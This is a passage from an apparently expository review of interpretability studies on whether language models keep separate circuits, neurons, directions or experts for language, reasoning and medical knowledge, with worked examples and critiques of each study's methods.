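Suppose the score is the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". The intact model scores 0.8 after "the keys on the cabinet" and −0.8 after the altered "the key on the cabinet", a gap of 1.6. A circuit that scores 0.56 after the original phrase recovers 1.36 of that gap, so its faithfulness is 1.36/1.6, or 0.85. A circuit from another task that scores −0.62 has a faithfulness of 0.11 and gives the wrong verb, "is", a much higher probability than "are".

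Circuits did better on tasks of their own kind. Median faithfulness was 0.11 when a language circuit did another language task and 0.14 when a functional circuit did another functional task. For the two mixed combinations it was 0.01 and 0.05. Grouping the tasks by this measure put all five language tasks together, separate from the functional ones. The same division appeared with larger and smaller units.

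This measure gives more weight to more important parts, so it can reveal a separation that overlap misses. Two circuits might share few connections, but those few could be important to both tasks. Still, the median of 0.11 is far below the 0.85 that each circuit achieves on its own task. The language tasks share some mechanisms, but most of what each one depends on lies outside the others' circuits.

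### Units that respond to sentences

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, and looked for units that responded more strongly to the sentences. Each unit was one number in the residual stream after a layer, so Llama 3 8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units.

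Switching off the 0.125% of units most selective for sentences greatly lowered ten models' scores on three language benchmarks, while switching off the same number of random units had little effect. When a random 1% of its units were switched off, Mistral 7B still completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", but when the most selective 1% were switched off, it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

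These results show that the units matter, but a model that can only produce "foxfool" would also fail any reasoning task that required a written answer. Hanna and colleagues also object that the method may have found outliers instead of a language network. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and slight changes to them can ruin a model. However, AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units with a statistical test that accounts for each unit's variability, so large activations alone would not put a unit at the top. Switching off units that have equally large activations but don't respond to sentences would help to test the objection.

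The same approach gave less consistent results for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for reasoning in three of the ten models and for social inference in four. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, extended the test to 16 models, five of which also process images. They found social units by comparing stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph, and mathematical units by comparing hard sums with easy ones. Switching off the top 1% of units did not cause significantly more damage than switching off random units. On all three social benchmarks, switching off the mathematical units caused more damage than switching off the social ones.

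This result doesn't show that social reasoning and mathematics share a mechanism. Jamaa and colleagues used only ten stories of each type, and a unit can respond strongly to a story without affecting the answer. Han and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, which may explain why they found more separation.

Language itself may consist of several abilities. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used a similar method on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and reports that various kinds of agreement share units. Grammar and meaning, however, can be impaired separately. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for small sets of attention heads whose loss causes symptoms like those of aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Some targets involved broken grammar, as in Broca's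 aphasia, and others incoherent meaning, as in Wernicke's. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. A classifier guided it towards the desired symptoms, so the results show that these impairments are possible, but not that the models normally keep grammar and meaning in separate modules.

### Recalling facts and reasoning with them

Naming lisinopril as the cause of the cough takes a fact about the drug and an inference from the timing of the symptoms. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) studied whether recall and reasoning depend on a model's weights in different ways. It used curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction. Each memorised passage has high curvature in a different direction, so these directions look flat when averaged over many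 texts, while directions that many texts use keep a moderate curvature.

The researchers split each weight matrix in the feed-forward blocks into components, each linking an input direction to an output direction. They estimated a component's curvature by multiplying a number for its input direction by a number for its output direction. If the input numbers are 4 and 1 and the output numbers are 3 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. To keep 80% of that total, the researchers would keep the first two components and delete the other two.

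Deleting low-curvature components from OLMo-2 7B made it recite less of its training text. It also got worse at recalling facts and doing arithmetic, but it could still answer questions from a supplied passage and reason logically. A model edited this way might forget that lisinopril causes coughing, but still draw the right conclusion if the drug's leaflet were in the prompt.

The edit damages factual recall and arithmetic but spares logic. This is only a single dissociation, so recall and arithmetic may be more fragile than logic. Han and colleagues place arithmetic and logic in one domain, whereas this edit separates them. The two findings are compatible, because tasks can share influential neurons and still depend on different weights.

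Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) report in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* that disabling the parts linked to recall lowered recall accuracy by 15 points and reasoning accuracy by 2. Disabling the parts linked to reasoning lowered reasoning accuracy by 14 points and recall accuracy by 3. Random damage of equal size lowered each by about 2 points.

The evidence is thin, because the experiment used only 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions, so a drop of 15 points is four or five questions. A model could also answer some of the reasoning questions from memory. One states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. Fartale and colleagues describe the pattern as common to three model families, but their experiments used one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their conclusion that early layers handle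 recall and late layers handle reasoning also fits poorly with their results. The layers that consistently favoured reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, while those that favoured recall ranged from 3 to 25.

### Why the studies disagree

The main comparisons differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Units | Selection | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Feed-forward neurons | Top 0.1% by effect on the answer | Six tuned models, 24 to 123 billion parameters |
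| Hanna and colleagues | Connections between heads and blocks | Enough to recover 85% of performance | Five pretrained models, 2 to 8 billion |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Numbers in the residual stream | Up to 1% by response to sentences | Ten pretrained or tuned models, up to 13 billion |
| Jamaa and colleagues | Numbers in the residual stream | Top 1% by response to stories or sums | Sixteen tuned models, 3 to 90 billion |

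The measured separation between domains depends heavily on how many units a study keeps. When Han and colleagues kept only the top 0.05% of neurons, the overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap between them. The ratio was 2.1 for the top 1% and 1.4 for the top 5%. Hanna and colleagues' medians of 0.15 for pairs of language tasks and 0.11 for mixed pairs also give a ratio of about 1.4. Larger sets overlap more by chance, which explains some of the fall in the ratio. But a few specialised neurons, together with many shared ones that matter less, could produce both sets of results.

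The word "neuron" also has two meanings in these studies. Hanna and colleagues use it for the individual numbers that heads and blocks write to the residual stream, while Han and colleagues use it for the hidden units inside the blocks. Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with their kind of neuron and again found low overlap between most tasks. But the residual stream's axes are arbitrary, so there is less reason to expect one of its numbers to match one ability than there is for a hidden unit.

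Task choice probably explains much of the disagreement about language. Five of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural, and three of those five test words such as "this" and "those". Hanna and colleagues chose more varied tasks, and would probably have found a much more unified language circuit if they had used five versions of verb agreement. Near-duplicate tasks can't explain everything, though, because Han and colleagues also found that mathematics shares more neurons with computer code than with physical reasoning.

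Model size seems less important, at least among large models. In Han and colleagues' study, the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap was 3.5 for both the 24-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, 5.9 for one of the 32-billion-parameter models and 4.3 for the largest model. Li and Subramani also found task-specific neurons in models with at most 4 billion parameters.

### From tuned models back to pretraining

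Han and colleagues attribute their findings to the demands of next-token prediction. But all six of their main models had also been instruction-tuned, which could have created or sharpened the division. For example, the developers may have trained them on separate collections of mathematics, code and conversation. GPT-2, the only model in the study without such tuning, was also the only one that lacked the full pattern.

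Han and colleagues defend this step by citing earlier work, including that of Hanna and colleagues, as showing that tuning largely preserves a model's circuits. But Hanna and colleagues studied only pretrained models. They speculated that tuned models would give similar results, citing evidence that the two have similar features and that tuning mostly strengthens existing circuits. This makes the step plausible, but similar features don't guarantee that the same neurons stay the most influential.

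The evidence that separation arises during pretraining is strongest for language, because Hanna and colleagues found partial separation in models with no instruction tuning. The evidence for separation between social and physical reasoning comes only from tuned models. Researchers could test whether this separation also arises during pretraining by repeating Han and colleagues' analysis on the pretrained versions of the same models, with worked examples in the prompts to help the models solve the tasks.

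### The comparison with the brain

Han and colleagues argue that language models and human brains independently arrived at the same organisation. Their evidence is less direct for brains than for models. They acknowledge that nobody has measured brain activity during many of the 46 tasks, so they assigned those tasks to domains based on neuroscientists' general knowledge of each brain network. The match is therefore partly between models and the researchers' expectations about brains. The four domains also resemble ordinary categories such as calculation, objects and people, which a model might separate for reasons unrelated to the brain.

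Computer code supports the analogy better. In people, understanding code relies mainly on the network for demanding reasoning, even though code, like language, is written text with a grammar. The models likewise use many of the same neurons for code and mathematics.

The internal organisation of language in the models fits the account of the brain less well. The account that Hanna and colleagues set out to test says that a single language network responds to both grammar and word meaning, but they found little overlap between the models' language circuits. They also note that some neuroscientists question the evidence for such a network, or the idea of separating language from its uses at all.

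Brains save energy by keeping most neurons quiet, but the training loss does not penalise a language model for activating many neurons. Han and colleagues therefore argue that if language models specialise anyway, saving energy cannot be a necessary cause of specialisation. They suggest that avoiding interference between abilities may be enough, but they did not test this by varying the amount of interference during training. They also propose using neuron overlap in models to predict which brain network a new task will engage. Scanning people while they do the untested tasks would check both that prediction and the original assignment of tasks to domains.

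## Subject knowledge, with medicine as the main case

A developer might want to delete a model's medical knowledge, or to keep it and delete the rest. The experiments on broad abilities don't show whether either is possible, because medicine, law and history share the same language and much of their reasoning, and differ mainly in their facts and vocabulary.

### Removing code

Computer code was an early test case because it looks less like ordinary prose than any academic subject does. In a 2023 experiment on Meta's OPT and Galactica models, a researcher counted how often each feed-forward neuron was active on code and on general text, deleted the neurons whose activity was most skewed towards code, tested the model on both, and repeated the process. On a scale from 0% (both abilities decline together) to 100% (coding ability disappears before the other declines), the larger models scored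 about 65% to 75% and the smaller ones 45% to 65%. Separating Python from other code was much harder, with scores of at most about 35% even in the larger models.

Separation may therefore be harder when two kinds of text are more alike. Armstrong and colleagues tested this by applying the same method to languages and to academic subjects.

### Neurons for Chinese but not for biology

They compared four languages or formats (English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code) with four groups of exam questions (quantitative subjects, biomedical subjects, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science). Their three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, have 939,008 feed-forward neurons between them. For each neuron and category, they averaged the size of the activation over every token of every text, and calculated

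share = average activation on the category / sum of the average activations on all four categories

A neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each category. The researchers looked for neurons with a share above 0.60 for one category, which means they were more than 4.5 times as active on that category as on the average of the other three.

No neuron reached that threshold for a subject, but between 0.65% and 1.14% of each model's neurons did for languages and code. Even at the 99th percentile, a neuron's highest share for any subject was no more than 0.388. A probe could still identify the subject more than 85% of the time.

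For each category, the researchers then zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest shares, except for a few that are extremely active on all text. They subtracted the damage caused by removing the same number of random neurons. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Categories | Measure | Damage to the neurons' own category | Damage to the other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages and code | Rise in average loss | 1.82 to 3.37 | −0.060 to 0.006 |
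| Subjects | Fall in accuracy | 0.121 to 0.181 | 0.031 to 0.076 |

A rise of 1.82 in the loss means the probability of the true token typically falls by a factor of six. The most extreme case was Chinese in Mistral-7B, where the loss rose by 8.58, equivalent to the probability falling by a factor of more than 5,000. Removing the same neurons raised the loss on English by only 0.013. These languages are clearly separable by the standard of damage in both directions.

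Code can be separated from the three languages, but not from mathematics. Removing the code neurons lowered accuracy on 150 arithmetic word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points compared with random removal, even though the problems are in English. The effect was less specific to code neurons in Llama, where removing the English neurons also lowered accuracy by 13.3 points and removing the Chinese neurons by 10.0. The test is small, and random removal seemed to raise Qwen's accuracy from 30.7% to 36.0%, which the researchers attributed to sampling. Removing Qwen's code neurons lowered its accuracy by 17 points compared with random removal, but by 12 compared with the intact model.

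### How firm the subject result is

The result for subjects is less clear-cut than the absence of selective neurons suggests. Averaged over the four subjects, removing a subject's neurons did up to 2.4 times as much damage to that subject as to the others. The paper reports the damage in "accuracy points" without stating the scale. The figures are probably fractions, since a loss of 0.121 percentage points would be less than one exam question. If so, removing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 percentage points more than removing random ones, which hardly fits the paper's description of the damage as "flat and undifferentiated from random". But the average ratio of 2.4 doesn't establish that the subjects are separate, because removing the elementary science neurons harmed every subject, and removing any of the other three groups did similar damage within and across subjects.

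Averaging over tokens can also hide a specialised neuron. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on drug names and 0.5 on every other token. If each medical question has 20 tokens, one of which is a drug name, the neuron's average is (5 + 19 × 0.5)/20 = 0.725 for medicine and 0.5 for each of the other three subjects. Its medical share is 0.725/2.225, or 0.33, so the method would classify it as unselective even though it is ten times as active on drug names as on other tokens.

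The categories also overlap. Biology questions appear under both biomedical subjects and elementary science, so a neuron equally active on both and inactive elsewhere would have a highest share of only 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that finer categories might reveal more structure.

They also point to the low overlap between the neuron sets for different languages, but it is not evidence of separation here. The Jaccard index is at most 0.003, while two random sets, each containing 2% of the neurons, would have an index of about 0.010. Most pairs of subjects also fell well below 0.010. The selection method produces this low overlap, because a neuron with an unusually high share for one category has less left for the others. The case for separate languages therefore depends on the ablations.

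In those ablations, the researchers measured languages by loss on running text and subjects by multiple-choice accuracy. Measuring loss on medical and legal prose would make the comparison fairer. Choosing neurons by their effect on the answer might also give a different result. Han and colleagues did this for broad abilities in one model and found that removing same-domain neurons did 2.6 to 12.9 times as much damage as removing neurons from other domains, depending on how many they removed.

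The paper gives inconsistent figures for how concentrated the language neurons are. In its list of contributions, 2% of neurons account for about 94% of the greatest damage observed, but in its results section the average is 72%. The lower figure is safer because the paper includes the analysis behind it.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute their findings to the training data. They argue that Chinese and English use different tokens, so training on one mostly leaves the other's neurons unchanged, whereas biology and physics questions share most of their words. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model on altered data. Their supporting evidence is also doubtful. They explain the effect of the Chinese neurons on arithmetic by how much Chinese mathematics each model presumably saw. Yet removing those neurons lowered Llama's arithmetic score by 10 points and Qwen's by only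 1.3, although Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba and has probably seen more Chinese mathematics.

Neurons that matter for medicine can also matter for other subjects. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025), switching off the 1% of neurons most active on medical text reduced medical performance by 20%, and switching off 5% reduced it by 62.6%. But many of those neurons may be highly active on all text, in which case switching them off would also reduce performance in other subjects. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a Llama model with a version trained further on medicine. Removing 20 components reduced both models to chance on one jargon task, but on another task targeted removal did little more harm than random removal. Removing the components found in either model did similar damage to the other, so the extra medical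 training seems to have adjusted existing knowledge without changing where it is stored.

### Directions for kinds of disease

Results for directions are more positive than those for neurons. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied 17 diagnostic categories in hospital discharge summaries. The categories are chapters of the ICD-9 classification of diseases, and professional coders had assigned each summary's main diagnosis. The paper reports a total of 8,617 notes, but its counts for the chapters add up to 9,217.

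The researchers averaged sparse autoencoder features over each note's tokens. For each chapter, they subtracted the average for notes outside the chapter from the average for notes inside it, and converted the difference back into a direction in the residual stream. They also tested how well a single feature could identify a chapter, using the AUC. This is the probability that a random note from the chapter scores higher than a random note from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. The best single features averaged 0.80 to 0.92 in the five Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the six Gemma models. A full probe, which combines thousands of activations, did only slightly better than the best of these.

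The researchers compared these scores with other readings of the model's activations, but not with a classifier that uses only the words of the notes. This is a serious gap because the notes still included their "Discharge Diagnosis" section, so a program that counted words might identify most heart patients from that section.

They argue that the features respond to the clinical situation rather than to vocabulary. For each chapter, they took the ten best features and counted how many were active on other texts. In the Qwen models, a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction" activated 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten on average, notes from a neighbouring chapter activated 0.3 to 0.6, and sentences about sport or food activated almost none. The features therefore do not respond to hospital language in general, but they could still respond to specific words. A full note also names heart drugs,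 tests and parts of the heart, and features for those words would be inactive on a three-word diagnosis too.

A test on text written in a different register is more persuasive. The researchers applied the directions from the discharge notes, without any adjustment, to text from a collection of patients' questions. They calculated

retention = (AUC on the new text − 0.5) / (AUC on discharge notes − 0.5)

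The AUC fell from 0.868 to 0.815 in Qwen3.5-27B, which kept 86% of its margin above chance (0.5), and from 0.792 to 0.630 in Qwen3-8B-Base, which kept 45%. The directions therefore capture more than the phrasing of hospital letters, though patients and doctors use many of the same names for drugs and organs.

### Four controls on steering

To test whether the models respond to these directions, the researchers listed the 17 chapters as lettered options and asked for the letter of the main diagnosis. They added the correct chapter's direction at the last token of the prompt, chose the best layer and strength on half of the notes, and measured the effect on the other half. Four controls addressed other explanations:

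- Shuffling the chapter labels before building the directions tests whether the procedure produces useful directions even without real diagnoses.
- Adding the direction for a wrong chapter tests whether any push towards medical content would help.
- Adding random directions of the same size tests whether any disturbance would help.
- Adding the direction that the output layer uses for the correct letter tests whether the chapter's direction is only a disguised way of choosing that letter.

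In the Qwen models, the chapter directions raised the probability of the correct letter by 0.033 to 0.094 more than random directions did. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the chapter directions were nearly perpendicular to the answer-letter directions, and adding those instead did not reproduce the effect. The effect was much smaller in the Gemma models.

| Model | Change in probability of the correct letter | Advantage over random directions |
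|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, pretrained | 0.0058 | 0.041 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 0.0154 | 0.011 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.0057 | −0.003 |
| Gemma-3-27B, pretrained | 0.0015 | 0.033 |
| Gemma-3-27B, instruction-tuned | 0.0014 | 0.000 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.0193 | 0.025 |

The last column overstates how much the chapter direction helped the two pretrained models. Most of the advantage arises because random directions lowered the probability of the correct letter, by 0.035 and 0.032. In MedGemma-4B and the instruction-tuned 27B model, the chapter direction was no better than a random one.

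The push may have been too weak. For every Gemma model, the best strength was the largest tested, 100. In the small instruction-tuned Gemma, a typical difference between chapters was 667 units long at one layer, so a push of 100 was only 15% as large. In Qwen3-8B-Base the typical difference was 18, so the chosen strength of 30 was more than one and a half times as large. When the researchers scaled the push to each model and applied it while the model wrote out a diagnosis, the small Gemma gave 1.2 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases, close to the gains of 1.1 and 2.3 in two Qwen models. The Gemma gain was not statistically significant, and this test did not include the 27B models.

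The prompt printed in the paper also pairs 11 of the 17 chapter names with the wrong range of codes. For example, it lists circulatory diseases with codes 460 to 519, which belong to respiratory diseases. A model that relied on the codes would choose a different letter from one that relied on the names, which could distort every model's results.

Telling a model in the prompt that it was a specialist in the relevant field strengthened the matching direction and raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points across ten models. Naming the right specialty also hints at the answer, but a simple hint would not explain why naming a wrong one barely lowered accuracy.

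### Readable at every depth, effective at few

Steering worked well at only some of the depths where the chapters were readable. This is probably because information in the residual stream stays readable until a later layer cancels it, but a change to the stream affects the answer only if a later part of the model uses it. Suppose the parts that choose the letter read the chapter direction at layer 25. Adding the direction at layer 20 can change the answer, while adding it at layer 30 changes only a probe's output. Adding it at layer 3 might also leave the answer unchanged, if the layers in between transform or overwrite it.

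The reading and the steering also used different tokens. The researchers read the chapter from an average over all the note's tokens but added the direction only at the last token of the prompt. A layer can hold information about the diagnosis at the word "infarction" before attention heads have carried any of it to the last token, where the model answers.

II-Medical-8B, a Qwen model trained on medical material, gave the same letter for about 98% of notes, even though its activations strongly distinguished the chapters. Adding the right direction to those activations raised the average probability of the correct letter from 0.062 to 0.135. Evaluating only the model's answers would have missed most of the information in its activations.

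### Drug groups

In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how two Llama-based models represent groups of drugs, such as ACE inhibitors. They asked the models two-option questions, such as whether ergotamine or araldite is a vasoconstrictor (a substance that narrows blood vessels). Changing "vasoconstrictor" to "bronchoconstrictor" made the other option correct. The researchers then copied activations from the model's run on the original question into its run on the altered one, and measured how far the answer moved back towards the original.

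Copying the activations at the name of the drug group worked in roughly the first ten layers. Tokens in the middle of the name mattered more than its last token, whereas earlier work on general facts had found the strongest effect at the last token of the subject's name. The wording of drug group names may explain the difference. "Vasoconstrictor agents" and "bronchoconstrictor agents" end in the same word, so the last token does little to distinguish them until attention heads bring information to it from earlier tokens.

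This experiment shows that the models use the name of the drug group to choose an answer. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that early layers store knowledge of the groups. Copying the whole name before the first layer is the same as changing the question back, so early layers should show a strong effect no matter where the model stores its knowledge of ergotamine.

The probes have a similar weakness. They distinguished two pairs of drug groups with opposite effects on the same targets, such as alpha-agonists and alpha-antagonists. Probes on single tokens did little better than chance, while probes on the sum of all the tokens in the group's name were nearly perfect. But the summed probes were already perfect before the first layer, where the activations contain only the words. Every prompt about alpha-agonists contained the same name, so a probe could succeed just by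 recognising that name.

### A direction without neurons of its own

Armstrong and colleagues found no neurons devoted to a subject, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues found directions for kinds of disease. Both findings can be right if a subject slightly changes the activity of many neurons.

Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons with an average activation of 1.0. Medical text raises the average to 1.1 for half of them and lowers it to 0.9 for the other half, and each neuron's activation has a standard deviation of 1 across texts. A neuron in the first half has a medical share of 1.1/4.1, or 0.27, barely above the 0.25 for a neuron with no preference. Its activation on a single text is almost no help in identifying the subject.

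A probe can add up the first half and subtract the second. Medical text raises the total by 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000. If the neurons vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is √10,000 = 100, so medical texts lie ten standard deviations above the rest and the probe is almost never wrong. Switching off 200 of these neurons, or 2%, reduces the gap only to 9.9 standard deviations. Real neurons do not vary independently, so the actual gap would be smaller, but a subject can still be easy for a probe to detect and hard to remove by switching off individual neurons.

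Erasing the medical direction might work better if the directions for other subjects are at right angles to it, but neither study tested this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues steered between diseases without measuring the effect on law or history, and Armstrong and colleagues removed only neurons. The two studies examined different models at different levels of detail, so their results are compatible but don't confirm each other.

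### Letting the neurons group themselves

The choice of categories might explain why a study finds no subject neurons, since a model may divide up knowledge differently from a university. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, avoided choosing categories in advance. They recorded how strongly each neuron in three Qwen2.5 models responded to each of a large set of instructions. An algorithm then divided the neurons and the texts into matching groups, called modules, by maximising

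score = average activation within modules × balance of module sizes

The balance term prevents one module from absorbing nearly everything. The algorithm moves each neuron to the module that most improves the score, does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

The modules corresponded to recognisable topics, including programming, mathematics and writing. With more modules, writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. A simple classifier given only each module's average activity identified a text's category with up to 82% accuracy. Ordinary clustering methods reached about 80%, so most of the structure does not depend on this particular algorithm.

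However, the method assigns every neuron to exactly one module, so it would produce separate modules even if most neurons served several topics. The classifier shows only that module activity carries information about the topic. The main experiments did not switch off a module to see which abilities got worse.

### Experts that don't follow subjects

Mixture-of-experts models are divided into parts by design. Each feed-forward block consists of many smaller networks, called experts. For every token, a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. One guess is that the experts specialise by subject, with one handling medicine and another law.

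Standard training mostly doesn't produce experts that specialise by subject. In a study described below, Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens by the experts that processed them in a model with standard training. The groups corresponded to kinds of word, such as prepositions, definite articles and proper names, so the words of a single medical document went to many different experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) similarly found that experts in late layers perform narrow operations, such as closing a bracket in a formula, on texts about any subject.

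In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) instead describe each expert as handling an assortment of unrelated narrow topics. For every expert in one layer of each of two models, they took the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They sorted these features into about 50 groups by meaning. If each expert had a single topic, its features would all fall into one group. Each expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B, compared with about 16.6 if the features were assigned at random. Experts therefore have some thematic unity, but far less than an expert dedicated to medicine would need.

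Lasy and colleagues give two reasons for this arrangement. First, unrelated topics rarely occur together, so an expert can handle several of them with little interference, as the toy models of superposition would predict. Second, training penalises a router that uses some experts much more than others. If a training batch contains only a few documents, the router can avoid this penalty only by spreading each document over many experts.

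Other work does find experts that favour a subject. *What Gets Activated* (2026) increased and reduced the weight of such experts in three models. The models scored 1.2 to 5.5 points higher on mathematics and general knowledge tests with the weight increased than with it reduced. These effects are small for experts that supposedly hold a subject's knowledge.

### Medical neurons spread over many experts

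In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored the neurons in each expert by how much they added to their layer's output. The score used the neuron's activation, the router's weight for its expert and the size of the neuron's outgoing weights. In six models, they selected the top 6.25% of neurons for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code.

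The neurons selected for two samples of text from the same domain overlapped by 58% to 74%, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains and about 6% expected by chance. The format of the text accounts for some of the overlap within a domain, since multiple-choice questions and longer written answers on the same subject overlapped by only 35% on average.

Most neurons specific to a single domain were in experts where that domain was over-represented. Those experts also held neurons for other domains, so an expert where medicine is over-represented may not be specific to medicine. This helps to explain why studies of whole experts disagree.

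The researchers also removed the top 10% of neurons for each domain. The table gives percentage accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about medical research. The last two columns are for neurons selected on two formats of medical text.

| Model | Intact | Random 10% removed | Medical neurons removed (written answers) | Medical neurons removed (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
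| Qwen3 | 69.2 | 62.8 | 36.0 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 65.4 | 60.2 | 52.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3.6 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 63.4 | 38.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 53.4 | 52.4 | 48.6 | 42.8 |
| OLMoE | 60.6 | 60.2 | 49.4 | 44.2 |

In all five models, removing medical neurons did more harm than removing random ones. But always answering "yes" would score 55.2%, so scores below that may be due more to a change in how often the model gives each of the three answers than to lost knowledge. In a sixth model, Qwen1.5, accuracy rose from 14.6% to as much as 46.4%, because the intact model had answered "maybe" to almost everything.

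The damage was much clearer for code, where removing the top neurons reduced programming scores to between 0% and 0.4%. Zhou and colleagues tested each removal only on tasks from its own domain, so the experiment doesn't establish that medical knowledge is separable from other subject knowledge. The medical neurons are necessary for this medical test, but they might be just as necessary for history.

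The same study addresses whether specialisation arises before instruction tuning, a question the work on broad abilities left open. In OLMoE, the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap was already about 50 percentage points after 20 billion tokens of pretraining, and it stayed between 48 and 52 points through all later stages. The neurons involved changed a great deal during pretraining, with a correlation of only 0.337 between their importance rankings at the start and end, but later training barely altered the rankings. At least in this kind of model, specialisation by domain comes from pretraining.

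### Making experts follow topics

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) changes the training to make experts specialise by topic. Words in one document usually concern the same subject, so *EMO* makes them share a limited pool of experts. The router averages each expert's score over the document, and the experts with the highest averages form the pool.

The table shows an invented case with four experts, a pool of two and one active expert per token.

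| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| lisinopril | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| cough | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

Experts 1 and 4 form the pool. A standard model would send "cough" to expert 2, but here it must go to expert 4, which also handles "lisinopril". Over many documents, this pushes experts to learn material that tends to occur together, without anyone labelling a document as medical.

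To make the method work, the researchers also varied the size of the pool at random from document to document, because a model trained with one fixed size did badly with any other. They balanced the use of experts over many documents at once, which removed the pressure Lasy and colleagues describe to scatter each document across experts.

They trained a model on a trillion tokens, with 128 experts per layer and eight of them processing each token. For comparison, they trained a standard model on the same data. Tokens in the new model fell into groups such as health, politics, and film and book reviews. They also measured how similar expert use was between pairs of the 24 web topics that Wettig and colleagues defined. On a scale where 1 means identical use, most pairs scored above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in the new one.

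The new model also lost little accuracy when the researchers deleted most of its experts. For each subject in a general knowledge exam, they kept only the experts that the router used most on a few sample questions. With a quarter of the experts left, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 or more in the standard model. With an eighth left, it fell by about 3 points, compared with 15.

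The full model paid a modest price for this.

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| General knowledge exam (MMLU) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| Harder version of the exam (MMLU-Pro) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO did slightly worse than the other model on four of the five measures, though Wang and colleagues describe the two as matching. Both models are weak by current standards. Guessing would score about 25% on the general knowledge exam, so neither had much subject knowledge to lose when the researchers deleted experts.

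EMO also bears on Armstrong and colleagues' proposal that a model develops separate parts only where its training data use different tokens. Wang and colleagues trained both models on the same text, and only the one with document pools developed experts for topics. How a model processes its training text can therefore matter as much as the text itself, although this experiment concerned whole experts, not individual neurons.

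Keeping only the health experts shows that they are nearly sufficient for questions about health, but not that they are necessary, because the deleted experts might also hold medical knowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off biomedical experts where misuse is a risk. To test that, they would have to delete only the health experts and check whether the model stops connecting lisinopril with a cough but still answers questions about law and history.

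## The model's picture of the patient

Patient modelling can involve at least three abilities. A model can keep track of stated facts, such as the patient's age and the date she started lisinopril. It can infer traits she never mentions, such as her education. It can also infer what she believes and wants, such as her suspicion that she has cancer and her hope that a scan will settle it. Predicting the word "frightening" depends mostly on this third ability. It is also the ability closest to the social tasks whose neurons Han and colleagues found hardest to separate from the rest. Most of the direct evidence concerns facts and traits.

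### Stated facts about a patient

In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) mapped the layers where five open models handle age, symptoms, diseases and drugs. They looked for clusters in the activations, measured how sensitive the loss was to each layer's weights, deleted layers one at a time, and patched activations between prompts. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, they placed age in layers 0 to 5, symptoms in layers 0 to 9 and 15 to 40, diseases in layers 0 to 5 or 27 to 37, and drugs in layers 15 to 45. On this map, a patient's age shares layers with symptoms and possibly diseases, but not with drugs.

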